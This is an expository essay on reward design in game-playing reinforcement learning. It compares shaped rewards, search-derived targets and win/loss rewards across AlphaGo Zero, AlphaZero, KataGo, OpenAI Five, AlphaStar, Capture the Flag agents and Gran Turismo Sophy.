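| Input | 48 planes of Go features | Stones and recent history | Pieces, recent history and counters that the rules require | Nearly the same as AlphaZero |
| Rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a learned model |
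| Search during training | None | 1,600 simulations per move | 800 simulations per move | 800 simulations per move |
| Reward | Win or loss | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | Win, draw or loss |
| Training | About four weeks on 50 GPUs | 4.9 million games in 3 days; a larger version, 29 million in 40 days | 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for self-play; 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi, 13 days for Go | 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training, per game |
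| Main result | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee after 3 days | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish | Matched AlphaZero, slightly better in Go |

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the ambition behind this work as superhuman performance "with no human input". The AlphaGo Zero paper specifies what remained: perfect knowledge of the rules, a scoring method that works even on unfinished positions, a network shaped like the board, and the board's symmetries. The team also tuned the search settings to improve the program's play.

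### What the matches measure

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because too much else had changed between the two programs. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same set of games, a newer network design added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, so the network changes may account for a large part of that gap.

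AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, search and network design, but started from human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features and playouts. Master reached 4,858 Elo, against 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, and lost their match 89–11. At that scale, the human knowledge was unnecessary and perhaps harmful, although the comparison can't separate the effects of the human games, the features and the playouts.

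In another experiment, the team trained a network of the same design only to imitate human experts. It played better than the self-taught program at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. The imitator remained better at predicting the moves of human professionals, which suggests that the self-taught program had learned a different way of playing. The imitator's early lead fits the scaffold view, except that the temporary aid was a set of demonstrations, not a reward.

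### Hand-written evaluation in chess programs

The closest thing to a shaped reward in this history is in the chess programs that AlphaZero played against. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish, a world-champion program, judged a position at the time:

evaluation = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

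Each φ is a hand-made feature, such as material, pawn structure or king safety. Each w is a weight that the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The program looks several moves ahead, evaluates the positions where it stops, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force.

Such an evaluation works much like a potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem. If each move earned the change in evaluation it caused, these bonuses would add up to the final evaluation minus the starting one, so maximising their total would be the same as maximising the final evaluation. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, because the search usually stops in the middle of a game, where the evaluation is rarely zero. A program that overvalues pawns can win a pawn and then lose the game because of moves beyond its search depth.

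AlphaZero replaced this formula with a value network that had learned from the results of its own games. It beat Stockfish while examining 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and in several games it gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. The learned evaluation did better than a hand-written one that experts had refined for decades. But the two programs also used different search methods and hardware, and Stockfish had never used its formula as a training reward. Both programs estimated progress at every position, so the match compared two ways of making that estimate.

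### How search gives every move a target

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero receive one result per game but train on a separate target for every move. In each position, the network gives every legal move a probability, p, and estimates the final result, v. The search then runs hundreds of simulations from that position. Each simulation follows the moves that have the highest sum of two numbers:

average value so far + c × p × √(simulations through the position) / (1 + simulations through the move)

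The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second number is larger for moves to which the network gives a higher probability, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search includes this value in the average for every move on the path. A growing share of the simulations therefore goes to promising moves.

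The share of simulations that each move received becomes its target, π. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 5%, but the positions after the second move turn out to be better. The search might spend 480 of its 800 simulations on that second move, which makes its target 60%. The program plays a move chosen according to these shares and repeats the process until the game ends. It then labels every position in the game with the result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training reduces the loss

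(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term pulls the value estimate toward the result, and the second pulls the move probabilities toward the shares found by the search.

All 150 positions in a 150-move game are labelled with the same result, z, so they don't provide 150 independent pieces of information. When Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network on every position of the human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Training on one position from each of 30 million separate games nearly closed the gap, with errors of 0.226 and 0.234. Each search target, by contrast, compares the moves available in one position. If a player blunders and still wins, the search can mark the blunder as a bad move, whereas the result alone would reinforce it.

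This information also ultimately comes from wins and losses. Simulations that reach the end of a game return the true result, and the others return estimates that the network learned from earlier results. Those estimates are nearly useless at the start of training, so the search probably helps most near the end of a game, and reliable estimates then spread backwards to earlier positions. The search requires a lot of computation, since a 150-move game at 1,600 simulations per move takes 240,000 simulations.

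The original AlphaGo had no such targets in its reinforcement learning stage. It made every move of a won game more likely and every move of a lost game less likely, much as GRPO treats the tokens of a successful or failed answer. After a day of this training on 50 GPUs, the network beat its imitation-trained predecessor in more than 80% of games. The method assigned credit from outcomes alone, but it started from a network trained on human games. When DeepMind gave up the human games, it also brought search into training, replacing one source of dense feedback with another.

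Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search targets contribute in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same but replaced the search with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from the rewards that follow. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Search targets were therefore valuable even in a game that awards points frequently.

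### Why self-play keeps wins frequent

An outcome reward provides no learning signal when every attempt ends the same way. Self-play avoids this because the two sides are equally strong and every game of Go has a winner. Even random play produced a winner in AlphaGo Zero's training, since games stopped after at most 722 moves and the program then counted the score. About half of the training positions therefore come from the winner's side. At a success rate of 50%, a group of eight attempts contains both a win and a loss 99% of the time.

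Playing against an equal opponent also lets the program win without playing perfectly. If winning took 75 flawless moves and the program got each one right with probability 0.9, it would win about once in 2,700 games. Against a copy of itself, it only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponent. The opponent improves along with the program, so the odds stay even from the first random games to superhuman play. A beginner that trained only against Lee Sedol would lose every game and learn almost nothing.

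Chess is less favourable because of draws, which made up 839 of the 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Travel planning is less favourable still, because the budget and constraints don't become easier to satisfy when the agent is weak.

### Longer games

Silver and colleagues put a typical game of chess at about 80 moves and a game of Go at about 150, counting both players' moves. Zhang's survey puts an agent's attempt at 10 to more than 100 turns, so a game of Go is not especially short if one move is compared to one turn. But a turn can contain thousands of tokens, while a Go move is one choice among at most 362. A game of Dota 2 is far longer, at about 20,000 decisions.

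The board-game programs could also return to any position and try another move, limited only by computing time. An agent working with a local database may be able to do the same, but an agent that has just paid for a hotel on a live website can't return to the state before the payment.

MuZero was also tested on longer tasks, 57 Atari video games, where it set a new record for the average score. An Atari episode can last 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes, and MuZero chose an action every fourth frame, so it could make up to 27,000 decisions. It was rewarded with the games' own points, which usually arrive throughout play, and its value targets covered only ten steps before relying on the network's estimate. Its Atari results are therefore no evidence that an outcome reward is enough over 27,000 decisions.

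Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the first points come only after a long and precise sequence of actions. MuZero scored zero on it after 20 billion frames of training, while human testers averaged 4,753. Search can't help if it relies on a value network trained without any rewards. In self-play, a weak program still wins some games because its opponent is equally weak, but Montezuma's Revenge has no such opponent. R2D2, an earlier program without search, scored 2,061, so learning systems of the time could earn points in the game. MuZero used more computation per decision than R2D2 but evidently had no better way of finding the first reward.

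### "The Bitter Lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) generalises from cases like these to 70 years of AI research. It argues that general methods that take advantage of computation win in the end, by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers usually plan as if the amount of computation were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Doing so often helps within a single project, but over a slightly longer period much more computation becomes available, and simpler methods overtake the specialised ones.

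In one example, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* recounts that the chess methods that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He argues that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering knowledge and leave out what people have already discovered.

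AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master and AlphaZero's over Stockfish are good evidence for this argument. Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov is less clear-cut, because Deep Blue combined search with a hand-written evaluation function. That function is the part of the program that most resembles shaping, and hand-written evaluation remained standard in the strongest chess programs for another 20 years.

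Go was also an easy case for a system without hand-written knowledge. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, explains that nobody had found successful heuristics for Go, whereas game-specific programming had worked well for chess and shogi. A designer would have had few known rules for rewarding good intermediate positions in Go. In many agent tasks, by contrast, a failing test or a missing booking is easy to define and check.

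DeepMind also did not show that removing knowledge made AlphaZero strong. Silver and colleagues list Stockfish's specialised techniques and say that some would probably improve AlphaZero further, but that they left these techniques out to study pure self-play.

The essay's praise of search matters as much to the question of rewards as its warning about human knowledge. AlphaZero didn't need human guidance on individual moves because search provided better guidance automatically. This supports the prediction that general sources of dense feedback will replace hand-written ones, at least where a program can simulate its task exactly and play against an equally strong opponent. It doesn't support the stronger claim that enough computation makes dense feedback unnecessary.

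### KataGo and the return of Go knowledge

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) tested whether some of the discarded knowledge was still useful. The program, KataGo, kept AlphaZero's basic method, including the random start and the absence of human games, but restored several Go-specific elements. Its input again included ladders, the number of empty points next to each group of stones, and areas that the opponent can no longer capture.

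Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and which player would own each point of the board at the end, not just the winner. These auxiliary targets train the network's predictions but don't reward a player for holding a particular point. They help with credit assignment. After a loss caused by misjudging one corner, the result alone doesn't identify the mistake, but the ownership predictions have large errors in that corner. Wu suggests that predicting the parts of an outcome is likely to help whenever the outcome is a sum or combination of those parts.

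To measure each component's contribution, Wu repeated the first two days of training, removing one at a time. The factor in the table is how much more training the run needed to reach the same strength without that component.

| Component removed | Specific to Go? | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | Yes | 1.65 |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 |
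| Go-specific input features and small endgame rules | Yes | 1.55 |
| Mixing deep and shallow searches in the same game | No | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | No | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then correcting the targets | No | 1.25 |

If the factors multiply, the two Go-specific components together make training about 2.6 times as fast and the four general ones about 3.6 times, for a total of 9.1. The full system gained more. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, compared with about 74 GPU-years for ELF. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about 50 times less computation and attributes some of the gap between 9.1 and 50 to engineering differences. Most of the measured gain came from better general methods, as Sutton would expect, but the Go-specific components also contributed substantially.

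These factors measure learning speed, and a two-day run can't show whether a network without the extra targets would eventually catch up. But Wu found that the targets still helped at the end of those runs, when the programs played at about the level of human professionals. Wu writes that AlphaZero succeeds without such features but is "far from obsoleting them".

KataGo still used the additions three years later. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which trained opponents to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, describes it as the strongest publicly available Go program. By then, its latest networks had received more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 29 times as much as the original run. The extra targets evidently did not stop KataGo from improving at that scale, as the scaffold view suggests they might. Testing whether they also raised its final strength would require a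 second run of the same size without them.

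## OpenAI Five, a hand-shaped reward and two runs without it

Search gave the Go programs a target for every move, so they didn't need rewards for intermediate events. OpenAI Five, which was trained to play the video game Dota 2 in 2018 and 2019, had no search, and its designers wrote a detailed reward by hand. OpenAI also trained two agents on wins and losses alone, one for a one-against-one version of the game and the other for teams of five.

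### A game of 20,000 decisions

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, called the ancient. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march toward each base along three paths, or lanes. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items that make them stronger. A typical game lasts 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero 7.5 times per second, or about 20,000 times per game. It chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions on average, depending on the hero, and saw only the parts of the map near its own team.

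Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. OpenAI trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy and uses a critic to evaluate the policy's actions. The network started from random play and learned by playing against itself, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. Days later it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public. By the championship match, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). That figure covers only the updates to the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. OpenAI (2019) estimated the total practice at 45,000 years of play, or about half a billion 45-minute games.

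OpenAI also used hand-written knowledge outside the reward. Scripts controlled the heroes' item purchases, their ability upgrades and the movement of the courier, a unit that delivers items. (AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, relied on statistics from human games for similar decisions.) OpenAI also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes.

### What the designers rewarded

Members of the OpenAI team wrote the reward at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor changes afterwards. The table lists its main terms. The last column includes a time factor that, as the game goes on, shrinks every reward except the one for winning.

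| Event | Who receives the reward | Reward at the start of a game | Reward at minute 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Every hero on the team | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks, a building that guards the enemy base | Every hero on the team | 6 | 1.30 |
| Destroying a tower, depending on its position | Every hero on the team | 2.25 to 4.5 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Losing the courier | Every hero on the team | −2 | −0.43 |
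| Dying | The hero that dies | −1 | −0.22 |
| Gaining 100 gold | The hero that gains it | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Gaining 100 experience points | The hero that gains them | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Killing an enemy hero | The killer | −0.6 | −0.13 |

Before the time factor is applied, destroying one barracks or gaining 1,000 gold brings a larger reward than winning the game. Two-thirds of the reward for a building is given gradually as the building loses health, and the last third is given when it falls.

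The designers set a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy because a kill already brings so much gold and experience that they considered the total reward too high. They also subtracted 0.16 for striking the final blow against a creep, which left a total of about 0.4. Another term rewards changes in a hero's health along a curve, so that a point of health is worth five times as much near death as at full health. Each of these numbers is a judgement about how Dota 2 works, and the team never tuned the health curve after writing it.

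Berner and colleagues based the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. One reason is that an agent keeps its reward for gold even after losing the gold. A hero that gains 100 gold, loses it and gains it back earns 1.2 points, twice what it would earn by gaining the gold once and keeping it. A potential-based bonus would subtract as much for the loss as it added for the gain.

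One term in the reward penalized heroes for leaving their assigned lanes. During development, the agents had learned to move around one lane as a group of five, which brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning each hero to a random set of lanes in training and deducting 0.15 for every second it spent elsewhere. At the start of a game, the penalty for 34 seconds in the wrong lane would exceed the reward for a win. When Berner and colleagues later trained an agent without the lane assignments, they found that the assignments had provided little benefit.

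### Adjusting rewards for opponents, time and teammates

OpenAI made three adjustments to these rewards. One was to subtract the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the rewards of all ten heroes added up to zero. Without this step, both teams could have earned more by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. It also rewarded defence, because a team gained whenever it stopped its opponents from earning something.

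The time factor is

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the game began. It equals 0.6 at minute 10, 0.36 at minute 20 and 0.216 at minute 30. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, and late in the game they can kill whole groups of creeps at once. Without the factor, most of the reward would come from the late game and the agent would neglect the opening.

The last adjustment determines how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

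r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ, which OpenAI called team spirit, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 each hero keeps its own rewards, and at 1 the team splits everything equally.

If a hero dies at minute 30, the time factor reduces the penalty from −1 to −0.216, and the team's average is −0.043, ignoring the health the hero lost and whatever its killer earned. With a team spirit of 0.3, the dead hero receives 0.7 × (−0.216) + 0.3 × (−0.043) = −0.164, and each of its four teammates receives −0.013. With a team spirit of 1, all five receive −0.043. In both cases each opponent gains 0.043, because the dead hero's team average, which is negative, is subtracted from the opponent's reward.

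Sharing rewards makes credit assignment harder at first, because a hero that receives a fifth of the penalty for every death on its team has trouble working out which of its actions were mistakes. Without sharing, though, a hero has no reason to sacrifice itself for the team. In small training runs, Berner and colleagues found that a team spirit of 0 (no sharing) produced the fastest progress at the beginning, while 0.5 became the best setting as the agents improved. They expected full sharing to be best later still, but did not test this.

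### What OpenAI annealed

OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training. It also raised the discount horizon, which measures how far ahead the agent counts rewards, from 60 to 840 seconds. The horizon is the time between decisions divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/horizon) of its full value, so with a horizon of 180 seconds, a reward 180 seconds away counts for about 37%.

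These horizons are short compared with a 45-minute game. The next table shows how much a win worth 5 points adds to the agent's estimate of its future reward at two moments before the game ends. It includes Rerun, a second full training run OpenAI carried out after the championship match.

| Discount horizon | Where OpenAI used it | Win 10 minutes away | Win 30 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | OpenAI Five, lowest setting | 0.0002 | practically 0 |
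| 180 seconds | Rerun, at the start; small experiments | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| 360 seconds | Rerun, at the end | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 840 seconds | OpenAI Five, highest setting | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 hour | Five-player run with win/loss reward only | 4.2 | 3.0 |

For much of its training, OpenAI Five had almost no direct incentive to win during the first half of a game. Its feedback on opening play came mainly from hand-written rewards tied to gold, experience, health, kills and towers.

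When the agent beat the world champions, it still earned 6 for a barracks and lost 1 for a death, because OpenAI did not anneal the event rewards. Lengthening the horizon gave a distant win more weight relative to an immediate gain in gold, even though the reward values stayed nearly the same. When Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, its win rate rose up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, with diminishing gains. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 decisions, but all of these agents still received rewards for events along the way.

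### Two runs that rewarded only winning

Before OpenAI published details of its system, few people would have expected a win/loss reward to work. Machine learning researcher Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, guessed that the one-against-one bot had a shaped reward and wrote that using only wins and losses "would be insane", though barely possible.

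The guess about the bot was correct. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot received rewards for winning and for basic measures such as health and final blows against creeps. It beat several leading professionals in August 2017, including a former world champion. OpenAI (2018) then described an experiment in which a one-against-one agent received a reward only for winning or losing. The agent learned about ten times more slowly and partly levelled off midway through training, but it reached the level of semi-professional players. Its TrueSkill rating was 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one bot. (TrueSkill, like Elo, estimates a player's strength from match results.)

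The reward may not explain all of that 20-point gap. The win/loss agent trained on 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, whereas OpenAI used 60,000 cores and 256 GPUs of the same type for its 2017 bot. The tenfold slowdown is more informative, although OpenAI gave few details of how it measured the slowdown.

Berner and colleagues described the result of the later five-player experiment as surprising. They turned off all the event rewards and raised the discount horizon from 180 seconds to one hour. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155 and consistently beat a hand-written program rated about 100, which could defeat beginners but not amateurs. It needed far more games than an agent trained with the shaped reward to make the same progress.

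In other small experiments with the shaped reward, agents with the standard settings passed a rating of 175. On the five-player scale, an agent with an 8.3-point lead wins about 80% of games, so one with a 20-point lead would win well over 90%. Ratings from four identical runs differed by about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254.

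These TrueSkill ratings are useful only for comparing agents that played the same version of the game, because each rating measures an agent's strength relative to a particular pool of opponents. The one-against-one and five-player agents played different games against different pools, so the five-player agent's rating of 155 doesn't show that it is stronger than the one-against-one agent rated 70.

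The five-player agent's style also suggests that the missing rewards mattered in the opening. The agent coordinated fights well near the end of the game but played the opening less effectively. This fits Emadi's analysis of the critical horizon, since the final fights come shortly before the result, while opening mistakes come more than half an hour before it.

### What remained after the event rewards were gone

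The win/loss agents still had other help. The five-player agent kept its critic, which could learn to estimate the chance of winning mid-game. OpenAI trained on segments of 256 decisions, or 34 seconds of play, so only about one segment in 80 contained the end of a game. In the others, training used the critic's estimate at the end of the segment in place of the result. The agent therefore still had a dense training signal without the event rewards, but it had to learn that signal from wins and losses.

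Self-play also kept wins frequent, as it had for the Go programs. Even two teams of heroes wandering aimlessly would probably produce a winner eventually, because creeps keep attacking the enemy's buildings unaided.

Dota 2's length may also make it seem harder than it is. OpenAI pointed out that most actions, such as ordering a hero to move, have little effect individually. A hero that steps in the wrong direction can step back a fraction of a second later. If every decision had to be right instead, an agent that was right 99.9% of the time would get 20,000 in a row right about twice in a billion attempts.

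OpenAI also ran, by accident, a less severe test than removing all the event rewards. In creep blocking, a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, so that the first fight takes place closer to its own tower. OpenAI had trained the one-against-one bot in this skill separately, with a special reward. A team member later left a two-against-two agent training during a vacation and returned to find that it had learned creep blocking without any reward for it. In this case, longer training replaced one hand-written reward term. The other terms may have helped, since a better position in the first fight soon leads to more gold and experience.

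### Slow learning or a necessary reward

On the scaffold view, the two experiments show that outcome rewards work on a game of 20,000 decisions and that shaping only saves time. Both agents started from random play and became competent without any reward for gold or towers. The slowdown was large, but if it is a constant factor, enough compute will make up for it.

Supporters of the necessity view can reply that neither agent came close to the best agents with shaped rewards. Berner and colleagues describe the additional signals as important for successful training. A tenfold slowdown also matters a great deal when the original project took ten months. Rerun needed about 150 petaflop/s-days. If the slowdown from the one-against-one game carried over, repeating Rerun with a win/loss reward would take about 1,500 petaflop/s-days, nearly twice as much as OpenAI Five had used by the championship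 match. Shaping may well have been necessary for beating the world champions in 2019 with the resources OpenAI had, but this is a weaker claim than that long tasks will always need it.

OpenAI attributed its success to scale. The company had expected to need new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a long task into subtasks, but found that a much larger version of an existing algorithm was enough. Irpan (2018) was surprised that plain PPO worked for such long games, and raised the share of credit he gave hardware for progress in AI from 50% to 60%, with the rest going to software. The pseudonymous writer gwern called the system "incredibly simple", with no search, hierarchy or imitation, but listed basic reward shaping among its few components. The result is good evidence that scale can replace more elaborate algorithms, but much weaker evidence on whether it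 can replace shaping, because the system OpenAI scaled up had a shaped reward throughout.

Under the scaffold view, hand-written rewards should also eventually hold an agent back, and some evidence suggests that OpenAI Five's reward didn't perfectly track winning. While repairing a faulty update, an OpenAI researcher found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement. They also suspect that the reward influenced the agent's style of play.

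But no ceiling was evident at the level OpenAI reached. OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 and won in April 2019, with event rewards in place throughout. The company attributed the improvement mainly to eight times more training compute. Rerun, which also had the shaped reward, won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped it.

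### The missing experiments

OpenAI did not do a full-scale run with only a win/loss reward, which would be the most direct test. Its small experiments typically used 64 GPUs to update the network, compared with 512 for Rerun and up to 1,536 for OpenAI Five. Even a rating of 175 is from early in OpenAI Five's training, so the five-player experiment can't show whether the gap between the two rewards would narrow or widen near a championship level.

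The five-player experiment also changed the reward and the discount horizon together. Lengthening the horizon made sense, because at 180 seconds a win 45 minutes away would count for less than a millionth of its value. But a longer horizon adds noise, since each decision's estimated value then depends on many more later events. A shaped run with a one-hour horizon would have shown how much of the slowdown came from the horizon. Berner and colleagues also did not report testing the gold, health or building rewards one at a time, so a few of the reward terms could account for most of the benefit.

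An experiment using less compute would have tested whether shaping was only a temporary aid. OpenAI could have taken a skilled version of OpenAI Five, gradually reduced the event rewards to zero and continued training on wins and losses. OpenAI had already resumed training after a change when it tested longer horizons. If the agent had kept improving, shaping would have been shown to be necessary only for reaching a skilled level of play. If it had stalled while a copy with the event rewards kept improving, then even a highly skilled agent still depended on them.

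## Other games and robots with and without shaped rewards

Go and Dota 2 may not be typical. The rewards of several other game-playing systems and robots are well documented, and many of their designers also tested a version with part of the training removed. In these tests, outcome rewards mostly worked when human games, relabelled failures or a pretrained model made success common early in training. Self-play was less reliable than its record in Go suggests. In a racing game, the extra rewards specified part of what the designers wanted.

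### Human games instead of event rewards in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and armies, and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. The early agents in *StarCraft II* (2017) couldn't beat the easiest built-in opponent, whether they learned from the final result or from the game's own running score. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) found that a win/loss reward worked about as well as a handcrafted one against weak built-in opponents, but relatively poorly at difficulty level 7. This is expected, because an agent that rarely wins gets little feedback from a win/loss reward. Rewarding the running score had a different problem, since an agent busy raising it could miss its best chance to attack the enemy base.

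DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave it a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for delay (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. Before reinforcement learning, the agents learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players.

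The human games continued to provide feedback during reinforcement learning. Training penalized AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy, which gave it a signal at every decision. The main agents also received "pseudo-rewards" for following a strategy sampled from a human game. These depended on how closely the first 20 units and buildings AlphaStar produced matched the human player's, in order, and how closely everything it produced over the whole game matched the human's total production. The pseudo-rewards resemble shaping, but their targets came from recorded games, so nobody had to write down which strategies were good.

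Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of the human data in smaller experiments on one map, using an Elo scale on which a program that never acts is rated 0.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies and the rewards for following them | 1,540 |

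The agent without human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which was rated 418. Removing the human strategies and their pseudo-rewards lowered the rating by only 140 points, while removing all the human data lowered it by almost 1,400. Of the three uses of human data, the one most like a shaped reward therefore added the least. A win/loss reward was enough for a strong result when the agent started as a competent player and stayed close to human play.

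The experiments were much shorter than AlphaStar's full 44 days of training, so they don't show that an agent without human data would never learn. But Vinyals and colleagues explain why learning without it would be difficult. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them. Trial and error then leads it to avoid aircraft, even if they would eventually be better.

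### Event rewards tuned by evolution in Capture the Flag

A second DeepMind team had less success with a win/loss reward. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play on a randomly generated map. To score, a player must take the flag from the enemy base and carry it home while its own team's flag is in place. The team with more captures after five minutes, or 4,500 actions per player, wins.

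In Capture the Flag, an agent rewarded only for the game's result learned nothing, even with self-play, a critic and extra training tasks such as predicting rewards and controlling changes in the pixels on its screen. This failure may be partly due to a discount factor suited to frequent rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues list a factor of 0.99, and at 15 actions per second this reduces a win one minute away to about a ten-thousandth of its value. OpenAI had extended the discount horizon to an hour when it removed the event rewards from its five-player Dota 2 agent.

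The same kind of agent did learn when its reward was Quake's default points. It received 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when its teammate did, 2 for tagging an opponent carrying the flag, and 1 each for tagging any other opponent, picking up the flag or returning its own. A tagged player goes back to base. The agent's skill levelled off below that of strong human players.

The final agents had a separate reward for each of 13 events, and an evolutionary process adjusted the values. Thirty agents trained at the same time, each maximising its own rewards. At intervals, the system used past matches to estimate how often one agent would beat another. If one was clearly weaker, the system replaced its network and reward values with the stronger agent's. Each copied reward value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. In this way, reward values that produced winning agents spread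 through the population.

One comparison isolates the effect of these evolved rewards by keeping the rest of the training the same. In a test without opponents, pairs of agents trained with the default points averaged 14 flags per match, while pairs trained with evolved rewards averaged 23. A network that worked on two timescales raised the figure to 37. In full matches, a pair of the final agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players.

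Evolution used more computation to set the size of each reward, so the designers no longer had to do it by hand. They still chose the 13 events for which the agents received rewards and decided whether each would start with a positive or a negative value.

DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations, also received event rewards, for milestones on the way to a diamond. These milestones are unusually safe to reward because the game's rules make them necessary. A player can't mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe, or iron without at least a stone one. By contrast, gold in Dota 2 usually helps a team win, but a team can collect plenty of it and still lose.

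### Rewards that define good driving

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's program for the racing game Gran Turismo, shows that an extra reward can do more than speed up learning. In October 2021, four copies of it beat a team of four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its hand-tuned reward. The main term is how far the car has advanced along the track's centre line since the last decision. Other terms penalize leaving the track, touching a wall, sliding the tyres and hitting other cars. The program makes ten decisions per second, so a seven-lap race on the longest track requires more than 13,000 decisions.

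When a car drives alone, the progress reward is very close to the real goal, because the fastest car covers the most distance in a given time. The team also tried a fixed penalty for every step. The penalties add up to a measure of lap time, so this was close to an outcome reward. Lap times with it averaged above 130 seconds, compared with 114.5 for the standard reward. Both rewards favour fast laps, but only the progress reward gives an agent early in training immediate feedback that it is moving in the right direction.

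In races against other cars, the progress reward led agents to follow a fast opponent instead of overtaking, because following still earned progress and overtaking risked a crash. Wurman and colleagues added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it, so dropping back and passing again earned nothing extra. Without this term, the average team score in test races fell from 19.7 to 14.9.

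Self-play was also not enough. Copies of the program drove so precisely that an agent trained only against them could hit the car in front when a human driver braked slightly early. The team added slower and less predictable opponents. A retired competitive player also helped the team set up practice for situations that rarely occur in normal races, such as using an opponent's slipstream to overtake on a long straight. Human knowledge therefore influenced the training through the choice of situations as well as the reward.

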